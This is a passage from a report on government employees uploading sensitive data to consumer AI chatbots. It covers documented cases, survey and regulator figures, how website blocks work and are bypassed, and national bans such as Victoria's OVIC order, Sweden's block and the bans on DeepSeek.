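Another case inside DHS is better documented than most because a court opinion describes it. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, ruled on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, she described a body-camera recording in which an agent gave ChatGPT a short description and several images, then asked it to write the narrative for an official report. Ellis thought the practice damaged the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports differed from the video.

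The judge was concerned with accuracy, as was the lawyer who found the mistake about the doll in the Victoria case. But the agent also sent the images to an AI service. It is unclear whether the agent used a consumer account or what the images showed. If they included protesters' faces, the agent gave the service personal data as well as police material. The agent's camera recorded the upload, which became known because someone had sued the government for other reasons.

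### DOGE and agency data

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led in the first months of President Trump's second term. In February 2025, The Washington Post cited two people with knowledge of the work in reporting that DOGE staff had put Department of Education data through AI software to look for spending to cut. The two people said the data included internal financial records and personal information about people who managed grants.

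DOGE staff reportedly reached the software through Azure, a Microsoft cloud service that organisations rent under contract, so the case is closer to using an approved AI service than to pasting data into free ChatGPT. The dispute is mainly about whether DOGE staff had the authority to see the data and use it this way. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing three people, that DOGE was also analysing government data with a customised version of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Reuters could not establish which data DOGE had analysed.

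Official records do not show whether either report is true. Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining DOGE's access to data at six agencies. GAO found that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but could not determine how much the teams could see or do in those systems. The other two agencies, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not answer GAO's requests for information.

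The Department of Education told GAO that two of the six people on its DOGE team had access to its systems and network, but did not say at what level. The department disputed a report that one team member could see personal information in a particular system. If auditors cannot establish what someone could open, they are unlikely to find out what that person later copied into an AI tool.

### China's unnamed examples

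China's state security and secrecy authorities have published warnings about employees who use AI writing tools for confidential work. In one example, a researcher trying to finish a report quickly gave an AI application internal data and experimental results, and secret information leaked as a result. The authorities typically identify the people in these stories by a common surname and do not name the institution or the product, so outsiders cannot check the stories. Outsiders also cannot tell whether "leaked" means that a stranger obtained the secret or only that the researcher sent it to the company behind the application.

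The warnings are good evidence that Chinese officials take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because an agency warning the public has reason to choose a simple story with a clear culprit.

### Rank, permission and who noticed

| Case | Person and permission | Material | Who noticed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2025 | Acting director, with a temporary exception | Unclassified contracting papers, some "for official use only" | The agency's sensors | Four anonymous officials; CISA confirmed the permission |
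| Samsung, 2023 | Engineers and other staff, soon after the division allowed ChatGPT | Source code and the contents of a meeting | Samsung, by an unclear method | Korean press reports and a company memo |
| Chicago, 2025 | Immigration agent; permission unclear | Images and a short description | A judge, from body-camera video | Court opinion |
| DOGE at the Department of Education, 2025 | Cost-cutting staff; authority disputed | Financial records and personal data | People with knowledge of the work | Two anonymous sources |
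| China, undated | Unnamed researcher; permission unclear | Internal data and experimental results | Unclear | The government's own unnamed example |

At CISA and in Samsung's chip division, people uploaded the documents after the organisation had allowed access to ChatGPT, whereas the worker in New South Wales broke a rule by using a personal account. A stricter ban on unapproved tools would not have covered Gottumukkala during the exception, or the Samsung engineers in their first 20 days of access. Before giving anyone access, both organisations needed to limit what people could enter.

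Gottumukkala's rank made such a limit harder to enforce. He led the agency whose office handled his request for ChatGPT, and its employees may find it difficult to refuse their director or report an alert about him. Samsung could much more easily threaten its engineers with dismissal. Officials from the parent department joined the review of Gottumukkala's case, which gave it some independence, but they did not publish the result.

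His rank also helps explain why the case became public. A cyber defence chief who triggered his own agency's security alerts was an obvious story for Politico. If a junior contracts officer had uploaded the same papers, the sensors might have raised the same alerts, but four officials would probably not have talked to a reporter about it. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of which employees upload documents most often.

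## How many employees do it, and why

Nobody knows how many government employees have put sensitive information into a consumer chatbot. Researchers can ask employees, employers can examine network and browser records, and regulators can count the breaches that organisations report, but these methods give very different results. In a survey across 47 countries, almost half of the employees who use AI said they had uploaded company information to a public tool. Denmark's data protection regulator received at least 77 reports about public employees in almost three years.

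### What employees admit in surveys

The University of Melbourne ran the 47-country survey, and the consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 32,352 employees. Two smaller surveys covered only public servants: *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (KPMG in Canada, 2025) and *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (Public First, 2026), which Google sponsored. KPMG sells advice on adopting AI and Google sells AI services to governments, so both gain if agencies decide they need more AI.

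| Survey | Sample and dates | Percentage of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 32,352 employees in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Employees who use AI at work | 48% had uploaded company information to a public AI tool |
| KPMG in Canada | 349 Canadian public servants, July and August 2025 | Public servants who use AI at work | 50% used only public tools, 17% used both public tools and their employer's |
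| Public First | 3,335 public servants in 10 countries, November and December 2025 | Enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved tools | 64% used personal logins |

The Melbourne researchers asked employees how often they had done various things at work, including uploading company information into a public AI tool. Of the employees who used AI, 14% answered "rarely" and 34% chose "sometimes" or more. The researchers gave financial, sales and customer information as examples and described it as sensitive, but each employee had to decide what counted. Some might have counted a sales figure that was already public, while a child protection worker might not have counted a family's file because it does not sound like "company information".

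The 48% also excludes the 27% of surveyed employees who never use AI at work. If everyone else answered the question, about 35% of all surveyed employees had uploaded company information at least once.

Gillespie and colleagues found that government, health care and transport had the lowest AI use, with 43% to 47% of employees using it at least every few months. They do not give a separate upload rate for government, but after they adjusted for how often people used AI, careless or inappropriate use did not differ between industries. Fewer government employees were using chatbots, but those who do may therefore be about as likely as other users to upload something they shouldn't. The survey figures are two years old, and Gallup has since described a rapid rise in AI use among American federal and state workers, though government still lags behind the leading private industries.

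People tend to under-report behaviour that could get them into trouble, and the Melbourne researchers warn that their figures may be too low even though the survey was anonymous. While 47% of AI users admitted using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. Under-reporting may explain some of that gap, but several people can also hear about the same colleague. Employers probably learn even less when they ask their own staff by name. Only ten of the nearly 900 Victorian employees who had visited ChatGPT answered the department's email.

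Some employees don't know they have any AI use to disclose. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that grammar checkers and report editors can send text to outside AI services without government workers realising it. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT could send a confidential report to an AI company this way and still truthfully deny using a chatbot.

In the Canadian survey, about a third of the public servants questioned used public AI tools for work. The survey does not show what they entered, and many may only have asked for help with a speech. Only about 170 respondents used AI at all. KPMG aimed the survey at leaders and senior professionals and recruited some from its own clients, so the result may not hold for caseworkers or clerks.

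Public First's 64% figure covers only enthusiastic AI users in workplaces that score poorly on "enablement", its measure of access to approved tools and support. That score partly depends on whether employees use workplace tools or personal ones, so the group was bound to contain many people with personal logins. According to Public First's *Methodology*, the respondents had signed up to online panels that pay a small reward for each survey, so they may be more comfortable with AI than their colleagues.

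Surveys that ask directly about sensitive information give very different answers:

- 28% had submitted sensitive or proprietary material so that AI could complete a task, in a survey by CalypsoAI, which sells AI security software (National Law Review's *Rogue AI Usage and High-risk Data Processing Runs Rampant*).
- 43% shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, in a seven-country survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, and CybSafe, which sells software for changing employees' security habits (ASIS International).
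- 58% of 500 full-time American employees admitted pasting sensitive data into AI models (SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey*).

All three sets of results came out in 2025, so growth in AI use is unlikely to explain much of the difference. How the questions were worded and who was asked probably matter more.

### What network and browser records show

An employer's records do not depend on employees' honesty or memory, but a network log may show only visits to a chatbot, as in Victoria, or uploaded files, as in Eindhoven. To see pasted text, the employer needs software in the browser or a system that decrypts and inspects traffic. None of these records covers activity on a personal phone using a mobile network, such as a caseworker uploading a photo of a file.

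Many large employers lack good records of what staff share, even on work computers. *Two thirds of UK firms lack visibility over what staff share* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 333 IT decision-makers at British organisations with at least 7,500 employees. SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company data, commissioned the survey and would benefit if the results worried employers. Still, the respondents had little reason to exaggerate a gap in their own systems.

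No independent body has published browser measurements across many organisations, so the available figures come from security companies. LayerX, which sells software that monitors and restricts what employees do in their browsers, found that 45% of employees at the companies it studied used generative AI and that 77% of those users pasted data into it (Briefly's *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT*). That is about 35% of all employees, which matches the estimate from the Melbourne survey, but LayerX counted people who pasted any data, even a paragraph from a press release. LayerX also says that many users paste personal details or payment card numbers. Companies that buy browser monitoring may have had more trouble with leaks than other companies, or they may be more careful.

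Security companies also report percentages of different things. Suppose an office has 100 employees, and in one month 45 of them send 100 chatbot prompts each. Thirty-five of those users paste text into their prompts 20 times each, and seven of the 35 include a client's personal data in two of their pastes. Those seven are 7% of employees, 16% of chatbot users and 20% of those who paste. Their 14 sensitive pastes are 2% of all pastes and 0.3% of all prompts. A company could choose whichever figure helps it sell monitoring software or chatbots.

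### How 1% of prompts can involve most employees

Suppose that 1% of prompts contain sensitive information and that an employee sends 200 prompts a year, or about four a week. If every prompt independently has a 1% chance of being sensitive, the chance that all 200 are harmless is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one sensitive prompt is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

In a large agency where everyone used chatbots this way, about 87% of employees would send something sensitive within a year, even though 99% of their prompts were harmless.

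Real prompts are not independent, because sensitive ones cluster by job and in time. A press officer may handle almost no confidential information, while most of what a child protection worker handles is confidential. Someone who pastes in a case file often follows it with several questions about the same family.

Suppose instead that a tenth of employees work with confidential files and 10% of their prompts are sensitive, while nobody else ever sends a sensitive prompt. The average is still 1% of prompts. Almost everyone who works with those files will send at least one sensitive prompt during the year, but they are only 10% of the workforce. The same 1% can therefore mean that nearly nine in ten employees are involved or only one in ten. An agency could train one-tenth of its staff in person but would need something broader for nine-tenths.

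### What regulators hear about

A regulator learns of a breach only if someone notices the upload, recognises it as a breach and reports it. Pinsent Masons notes that employers and employees do not always know when a breach has happened or what to do next.

The Dutch authority warned about the problem early. In August 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024) described several recent reports of employees sharing personal data with chatbots, including one from a telecoms company where an employee had entered a file of customers' addresses. But the authority's annual statistics do not show how many such reports it receives. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026) counts 39,407 reported breaches of all kinds in 2025, up from 37,839 in 2024. Letters accounted for 25,189 of the 2025 breaches. Emails, cyberattacks and lost devices have their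 own categories, but chatbots do not. The authority may have put chatbot uploads among the 4,074 breaches it lists as "other". The report's chapter on AI is about criminals who use AI to write convincing phishing messages.

Even a separate category would count reports rather than uploads. Eindhoven covered a month of uploads in a single report to the authority, and an employee elsewhere who pasted in one customer's address could also add one report to the total.

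The Danish data regulator, Datatilsynet, received at least 77 reports between the start of 2024 and October 2026 about public employees who had shared residents' data with AI services, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). The broadcaster TV 2 obtained the count through a freedom of information request. The regulator received 49 of the reports in 2026, or about five a month, compared with just over one a month in the previous two years.

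The information included names, national identity numbers and health details. In one case, an employee at an after-school club gave ChatGPT photos of the children to make "funny football pictures" for the World Cup. In another, a prison service employee broke internal guidelines by entering inmates' personal data into ChatGPT, as Computerworld's *Brød retningslinjer* (2026) reported in August.

The increase could mean that more Danish employees are uploading personal data, that their employers have become better at noticing it, or both. On 1 December 2026, the regulator announced that it was paying closer attention to the problem because of the many reports (Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026)). The publicity will probably bring in more reports, whether or not employees change what they do.

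Denmark has more than 700,000 public employees. If 1% of them had pasted a resident's data into a chatbot once during 2026, there would have been more than 7,000 incidents, or over 140 for each of the 49 reports the regulator received. The 1% is an assumption, and employers don't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the reports would still be a very small share of incidents at any rate close to what employees admit in surveys.

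### Why employees do it

The simplest explanation is that chatbots save time. In its 2024 warning, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described employees using them to answer customers' questions and summarise large files, which also spared them tedious work. The Victorian child protection worker gave a similar reason. In the American survey of 500 employees, 40% said they would knowingly break company policy to finish a task faster, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Fewer may actually do so, because people can be bolder in a questionnaire than at work.

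Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who felt more strain at work also used AI more carelessly. The correlation was 0.31, which means that differences in strain account for roughly a tenth of the differences in careless use. The measure of careless use also included failing to check answers and hiding the use of AI, so the result is only weak evidence about uploads in particular. Using AI may cause some of the strain, since 26% of employees at organisations that used AI said AI had increased stress and pressure at work.

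Many employees have no approved AI service. Only 22% of the Canadian public servants said their organisation had implemented AI tools, although 48% were using AI for work. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to governments, blames slow procurement. It argues that an agency may take many months to approve a product, while an employee can open a free chatbot immediately. The argument is plausible, but Thomson Reuters does not measure how much the delay matters.

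The lack of an employer-provided AI tool cannot explain every case. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, in which 76% used AI tools they had found themselves and 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. At least 24% of employees therefore used tools they had found themselves but were not among the 52%, and most of them presumably had something better from their employer.

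Some employees may find a public chatbot better or more convenient than their employer's tools. Adam Lawrence, who runs IBM's business in the Americas, argues that many employees turn to unauthorised services because their employer's own do not meet their needs (Lawrence, in *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*). IBM sells AI tools to employers, so this is also a sales argument. The password company 1Password surveyed 5,200 office workers in 2025 and found that 27% had used unapproved AI tools, mainly for convenience and because they thought the tools made them more productive (Particle News' *Shadow AI becomes second largest shadow IT risk at work*). Neither company compared the quality of answers from approved and unapproved tools. Employees may also keep using ChatGPT because they learned it at home and it can draw on their earlier conversations.

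Unclear rules seem to confuse many people. In Public First's factsheet *Public Sector AI Adoption*, about two in five of the 345 British public sector workers surveyed were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for, and 46% said leaders gave no clear guidance. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. But confusion can also keep people away from chatbots, and Public First presents it mainly as a reason why AI use in Britain has stalled. In most of the Danish breaches, the organisations already had internal guidelines. Employees may have found them hard to understand, ignored them or never read them.

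Employees may also believe that a text is safe once they have deleted the names, though none of these surveys measured how common that belief is. The Victorian worker's claim to have removed identifying details may reflect that belief, or it may have been an excuse. The Danish after-school employee may have made a related mistake by thinking of personal data as names and numbers and forgetting that a child's face also identifies the child. A researcher could estimate how many employees think deleting names is enough by giving them several case notes without names, including one whose other details identify the family, and asking which they could safely paste into a chatbot.

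### Cause or association

Respondents in all of these surveys were questioned only once, so the results can show correlation but not causation, a limit Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge. In their survey, uploading company information or copyrighted material was most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those whose organisation had a policy guiding its use (56%), those who did not know whether there was a policy (38%), and those whose organisation had no policy (33%). The researchers write that this pattern "suggests outright bans may be ineffective", but it does not prove that rules increase uploading.

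A ban might increase uploading, but it also changes who is counted. If the percentages cover only employees who use AI, as the overall figure does, they leave out anyone who stopped using AI because of a ban. Suppose two organisations have 100 employees each. In the one without a policy, 70 people use AI and 33% of them upload something, which makes about 23 people. In the one with a ban, 30 people use AI and 67% of them upload something, which makes about 20. The rate among users is twice as high under the ban, but fewer employees upload anything. The 70 and the 30 are invented, and the survey does not show how many people stopped using AI because of a ban.

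Employers may also impose bans because their staff have already uploaded something, as Samsung did in 2023. Employees who upload documents may pay more attention to the rules, and so be more likely to know about a ban. Only 6% of employees in the survey reported a ban, so their organisations may be unusual in other ways.

The survey's results on training are also hard to interpret. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported careless or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without it, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Training might make people overconfident, or it might help them recognise their own mistakes and so report more of them. It might also attract people who were already using AI for more ambitious work.

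An agency could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could give an approved AI service to a randomly chosen half of its offices, then compare how much text each half sends to consumer chatbots. It would also need to survey employees anonymously about using chatbots on personal phones, because if they switched from work computers to phones, the agency could wrongly conclude that uploads had fallen.

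## Bans and blocked websites

A government can forbid its staff in writing to use consumer chatbots, or it can block the chatbots' websites on work computers. News reports call both measures bans. A written rule can cover every device, including employees' own phones, and can be limited to certain information, such as client files. But it works only if employees know and follow it, and the temporary worker in New South Wales uploaded the flood victims' spreadsheet despite a written rule against doing so.

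A network block stops even employees who have never heard of the rule, though only on devices and networks the employer controls. It also stops harmless uses, because it takes effect before the employee types anything. A caseworker who wants to translate a public leaflet is blocked along with one who wants to summarise a family's file.

### How a block works

When someone types a chatbot's web address into a browser, the computer uses a domain name system (DNS) server to look up the site's IP address, the number that routes traffic to the right server. An agency can run its own DNS server and set it to return no address for names on a list, or to send the browser to a page that explains the rule. With IP blocking, a firewall discards any traffic to IP addresses on a list.

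Some browsers can send encrypted DNS queries to an outside server, which bypasses the agency's list. IP blocking would still work, but large websites often share IP addresses with unrelated sites and change them without notice, so a firewall may block those unrelated sites or fail to block the chatbot after its address changes. Many large employers also route web traffic through a proxy, a computer that checks the name of each requested site against a commercial list of AI tools. The agency doesn't have to keep the list up to date itself, but it depends on the supplier to add new tools.

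A chatbot's personal and business accounts may use the same web address, in which case an agency that blocks the address also loses the business version it paid for. Some suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, let the customer's proxy add a marker to each sign-in request so that only the employer's accounts work. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this.

### What gets past a block

When an agency blocks chatbots using a list of banned websites, employees can reach a new service until someone adds it to the list. The agency could instead block every website except those it has approved, but a caseworker may need to look up a school, a clinic and a landlord in one morning, and someone would have to approve each site.

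If an agency blocks only ChatGPT and its rivals, staff can still send text to outside companies through other tools, such as Google Translate. Employees of Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, went before its disciplinary board accused of disclosing sensitive personal data by using Google Translate at work. The board has referred the case to a prosecutor, according to Green (2026), in *Använde Google Translate på jobbet*.

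AI features inside permitted software are harder to block. Search engines, PDF readers and video-meeting programs now include AI assistants, often at the same web address as the product. Blocking a shared address would also block the product, so the agency has to turn the feature off in the settings, if the supplier allows it.

A personal phone on a mobile network bypasses the agency's systems. A work laptop can bypass them too when an employee takes it home, unless the agency has installed the block on the laptop or routes the laptop's traffic through the office.

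Agencies also make exceptions, and senior staff are well placed to ask for them. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reported that CISA's acting director used ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the agency's block. Senior officials tend to handle more sensitive documents than most staff who are still blocked, so a few exceptions can leave much of the risk in place.

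### The Victorian order

The most detailed public example of a block is the compliance notice that OVIC issued to Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing after the case of the court report and the doll. It required the department to take six actions:

1. Direct child protection staff, by 24 September 2024, not to use web-based AI text tools for their official duties. This also covered tools that reach an outside model through a programming interface.
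2. Block 15 named tools for those staff, by IP address, DNS or both, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026.
3. Scan regularly for similar new tools over the same two years, so that it could block those too.
4. Prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, again until 5 November 2026.
5. Tell OVIC when it had carried out each of these measures, and how.
6. Report to OVIC on how well they were working, in March and September of 2025 and 2026.

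Eight of the 15 tools were chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, HuggingChat, ChatSonic and Poe. Six were writing aids (Grammarly, QuillBot, Wordtune, Jasper, Copy.AI and NeuroFlash), some of which an employee might install just to correct spelling. The last, ScribeHow, produces step-by-step guides. Poe offers many companies' models through one website, so if it had been left off the list, employees could still have used many of the models behind the other chatbots.

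Victoria's child protection department had until 24 September to direct staff not to use the GenAI tools, and six more weeks to block them. During those six weeks, child protection staff were banned from using websites that might still have been accessible. InnovationAus' *Vic child protection agency ordered to block GenAI tools* reported that both the ban and the block were required from 24 September.

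DeepSeek's chatbot shows why OVIC required the scans. It was not among the 15, and it became popular worldwide in January 2025, less than three months after the blocking deadline. The order also exempted AI features in common search engines, which kept ordinary web searches working. Some search engines now offer chatbot-style conversations and accept uploaded files, so the exemption covers more in 2026 than in 2024.

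Departments had to disable Microsoft 365 Copilot separately because it works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. A department that blocked Microsoft's web addresses could lose its email, so it would normally withhold the Copilot licence or turn the assistant off in the administrator settings. Organisations use Copilot under a contract, so this ban probably had more to do with accuracy than with disclosure of sensitive information.

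There is little public evidence that the department obeyed. On 16 October 2024, Georgie Crozier, an opposition member of the state's upper house, asked the minister for children, Lizzie Blandthorn, to confirm that it had complied. Blandthorn replied that the department was "acting on the recommendations of OVIC". Crozier then asked for a guarantee that the department had identified every document that staff might have drafted with AI. Blandthorn's answer, recorded in Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024), again relayed the department's assurances and gave no guarantee. The deadline for the block was still three weeks away, so she could not have confirmed that part.

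The four progress reports do not appear to be public, and neither the department nor OVIC seems to have announced what replaced the order when the two years ended last month. The department may have kept the block, lifted it or moved staff to an approved service. Victoria's privacy principles still require it to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. OVIC's summary of the order gives no end date for the written direction, so the rule against ChatGPT may still apply to staff even if the block has been lifted.

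Even if OVIC published the reports, they might not show whether the block worked, because the department can count attempts to open ChatGPT on its own computers but not on employees' phones.

### Sweden blocks ChatGPT and Claude

On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices (Regeringskansliet), which comprises the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff computers. The block applies to the browser versions, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that anyone who tries to open either one is redirected to Microsoft's Copilot. The redirect is more helpful than an error page because it immediately shows employees which tool they can use to finish their work.

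Swedish Radio had first reported the story three days earlier, based on internal documents. Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026), a report from the Swedish news agency TT, says the purpose of the block is to make sure staff use approved services. Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director, wrote on the staff intranet that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security". An agreement between Microsoft and the Swedish government covers Copilot, which the Government Offices approved after a risk assessment and added safeguards.

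Sweden's Government Offices blocked OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots but approved Microsoft's Copilot and directs its staff to it. All three companies are American, so the provider's country cannot explain the decision. In Victoria, by contrast, OVIC had the department stop child protection workers from using both the public Copilot and the version in Microsoft's office programs.

Some Swedish government staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric. Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* reports that the Government Offices developed it. However, a Swedish company also named Intric sells an AI platform to public bodies, so the Government Offices may have adapted an existing product. Platforms like this usually connect to the models through their developers' business services, under business terms.

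Reports disagree about what prompted the block. Anadolu Ajansı's *İsveç'te hükümet çalışanları yapay zeka araçları ChatGPT ve Claude'u kullanmayacak* (2026) attributes it to a review in early 2026 that found "problematic" use of AI in public duties. Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Euronews, adds that the review covered staff at Sweden's transport administration and led to the block. Dolejš, who links to Swedish Radio, names the agency as Trafikverket, which builds and maintains the country's roads and railways (not to be confused with Transportstyrelsen, which issues driving licences). Trafikverket's review found that staff had put sensitive information into ten different AI tools.

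Dolejš presents the review as support for the decision rather than its cause, which seems the safer reading. TT's report does not mention Trafikverket. Trafikverket is also an agency outside the Government Offices, so its review could not show what ministry staff were doing. Il Post reports, however, that some of them had also been using AI services without an agreement.

The block may not cover all the chatbots that staff use. News reports name only three services that the Government Offices has blocked: ChatGPT, Claude and, some time before them, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. If its staff use as many tools as the ten at Trafikverket, several others may still open on their computers, unless the office has blocked more than it has announced.

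Swedish agencies operate separately from the ministries, so each decides for itself whether to introduce a block. The Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs secure homes for young people and people with addictions, had already done so when TT reported the news on 23 October, three days before the Government Offices' block began. The Enforcement Authority, which collects unpaid debts, was still considering a block.

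### Bans on DeepSeek

Government employers that ban consumer chatbots in general do so because they have no contract with the providers, and they can lift the ban by signing one. A contract would not resolve the concern behind bans on DeepSeek, which is the country where the company operates. Its privacy policy in early 2025 stated that it stored users' data in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work regardless of any contract.

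Bloomberg News reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had connected work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days before the department's network agency began to block the chatbot's site. Some employees could still open it after that. Nobody has reported what any of the employees typed into it. The Navy had told its personnel on 24 January not to use DeepSeek in any capacity, so some of these employees were already under a written ban when the blocking began.

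Governments acted much faster than they had with ChatGPT. The main early measures differed in whom they covered:

| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of anyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | The digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use it |
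| Australia | 4 February 2025 | The Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices and prevent their use |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries blocked it on work computers, and the privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app until late April |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | The government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration |

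The most specific evidence came from South Korea's regulator, which reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to a second Chinese company, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped doing this by then. The finding does not show that Chinese intelligence read any of the prompts.

In the week before Sweden's block, the United States announced a ban on all products and services of a Chinese AI company, according to Закон і Бізнес, which cited Euronews. The article does not name the company or specify whether the ban covers only government users. A ban limited to government users would resemble Australia's, while one that covered everyone would go further than most of the early bans on DeepSeek.

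Bans based on a provider's country can apply even to text that is not sensitive. Australian federal staff may put routine OFFICIAL information into some public chatbots if their agency agrees, but they may not put anything into DeepSeek on a government device. One reason is that an app also collects details about the device and its user, and a foreign intelligence service might find it useful to know which officials ask about which subjects.

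The developer's home country matters less if the agency runs the model itself. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and an agency that runs one on its own computers does not have to send prompts to China. Bloomberg reported that thousands of Pentagon staff were using a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved platform that did not connect to Chinese servers. The remaining concerns are about the model's answers, which may be politically censored or contain insecure code. A ban on DeepSeek's website does not cover these uses, but a ban on all the company's products might.

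European governments could raise a milder version of the same objection to American providers, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad. Sweden evidently accepts that risk for Copilot. Whether a government bans another country's companies depends on whom it trusts as well as on how the service handles data.

### Do bans push use out of sight?

The main argument against bans is that employees keep using chatbots on their phones. The agency then loses what little it could see of this use, and staff who are breaking a rule will not ask for advice or admit a mistake. The high upload rates under bans in the Melbourne survey are consistent with this argument but do not prove it.

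No agency seems to have published figures on uploads before and after a block. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI cut off ChatGPT nationwide at the end of March 2023 after an order from the data protection regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy's Google searches and its use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, with those of other European countries. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose significantly within days.

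The Italian study is good evidence that some people will look for a way around a block. However, Italians were using their own computers and could install what they liked, whereas many agencies prevent staff from installing tools that bypass blocks on work laptops. Employees can more easily use their phones instead, but the study could not measure that kind of switch because the Italian block covered phones too.

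A block on work computers makes bulk uploads much harder, even if it barely affects short questions. The spreadsheet in New South Wales had more than 12,000 rows, so the worker would have needed about 300 photographs to copy it by phone if each showed 40 readable rows. The worker could have emailed the file to a private account instead, but that takes an extra step and usually leaves a record with the employer. A block does less to stop the caseworker, who could photograph the one page of the family's file that matters most.

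Blocking chatbots can increase the number of undetected uploads if enough staff switch to their phones. Suppose staff upload 100 sensitive files a month from work computers and the agency detects 30, leaving 70 undetected. After it blocks the chatbots, some uploads stop and the rest move to phones, where the agency detects none. The number of undetected uploads rises only if more than 70 of the 100 move. If the agency had been detecting only five, more than 95 would have to move.

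The objection that blocking moves chatbot use out of an agency's sight is therefore stronger for an agency that monitors well, as Eindhoven briefly did before it blocked public AI sites, than for one that sees almost nothing. The Victorian department could count visits to ChatGPT but could not see any prompts, so it had little visibility to lose. But even where there is little monitoring, an employee who uses a chatbot secretly probably won't ask a manager whether a particular file is safe to upload, while one who is allowed to use it for some tasks can.

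### Bans that were reversed

Some employers, such as Samsung, have lifted their bans after a supplier offered better terms. In March 2024, the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot after its cybersecurity office judged that the tool might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would give Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff in a trial. Microsoft had by then developed versions for government customers, so the House could reverse its decision and still consider its original concern valid.

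Italy's regulator ended its four-week block on 28 April 2023, after OpenAI added clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Three days earlier, OpenAI had given all ChatGPT users the switch that keeps their chats out of training. OpenAI did not present the switch as a response to Italy, but the timing suggests that the regulator's pressure helped. An agency that blocks ChatGPT on its own laptops has far less influence over OpenAI than a regulator that can close a national market.

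New York City's public schools restricted ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, mainly over cheating and wrong answers, and dropped the policy in May. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, wrote that the initial caution had overlooked the technology's potential and the fact that students would need to understand it in their lives and work. Because confidentiality had not been the main concern, the schools could lift the restriction without first obtaining a contract that protected pupils' records.

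## AI services bought or built for government staff

Staff who lose access to ChatGPT still need to summarise files, so many governments now provide them with an AI service. Some agencies buy business accounts from an AI company. Others give staff a government website that connects to several companies' models, or run a model on computers that the government controls. An employee's file takes a different route through each type of service.

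### A business account

With a business account such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the caseworker signs in through the agency instead of with a personal email address. The file still goes to OpenAI's servers, but the agency's administrators can decide how long to keep chats and can close the account when the caseworker leaves. OpenAI's staff may still open a chat in limited circumstances, for example to fix a fault or answer a legal demand.

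OpenAI says that its rule against training on business customers' chats also covers federal agencies. Agencies cannot inspect OpenAI's training data to check this, but the promise is contractual, so they can sue or cancel if OpenAI breaks it. ChatGPT Enterprise was also exempt from the 2025 court order that required OpenAI to preserve deleted chats.

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot passes a request to the model, it searches the employee's emails, documents and meeting notes for relevant material and attaches what it finds. A caseworker who asks for "the family's history since 2022" can therefore send the model several files without pasting anything.

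### A government gateway

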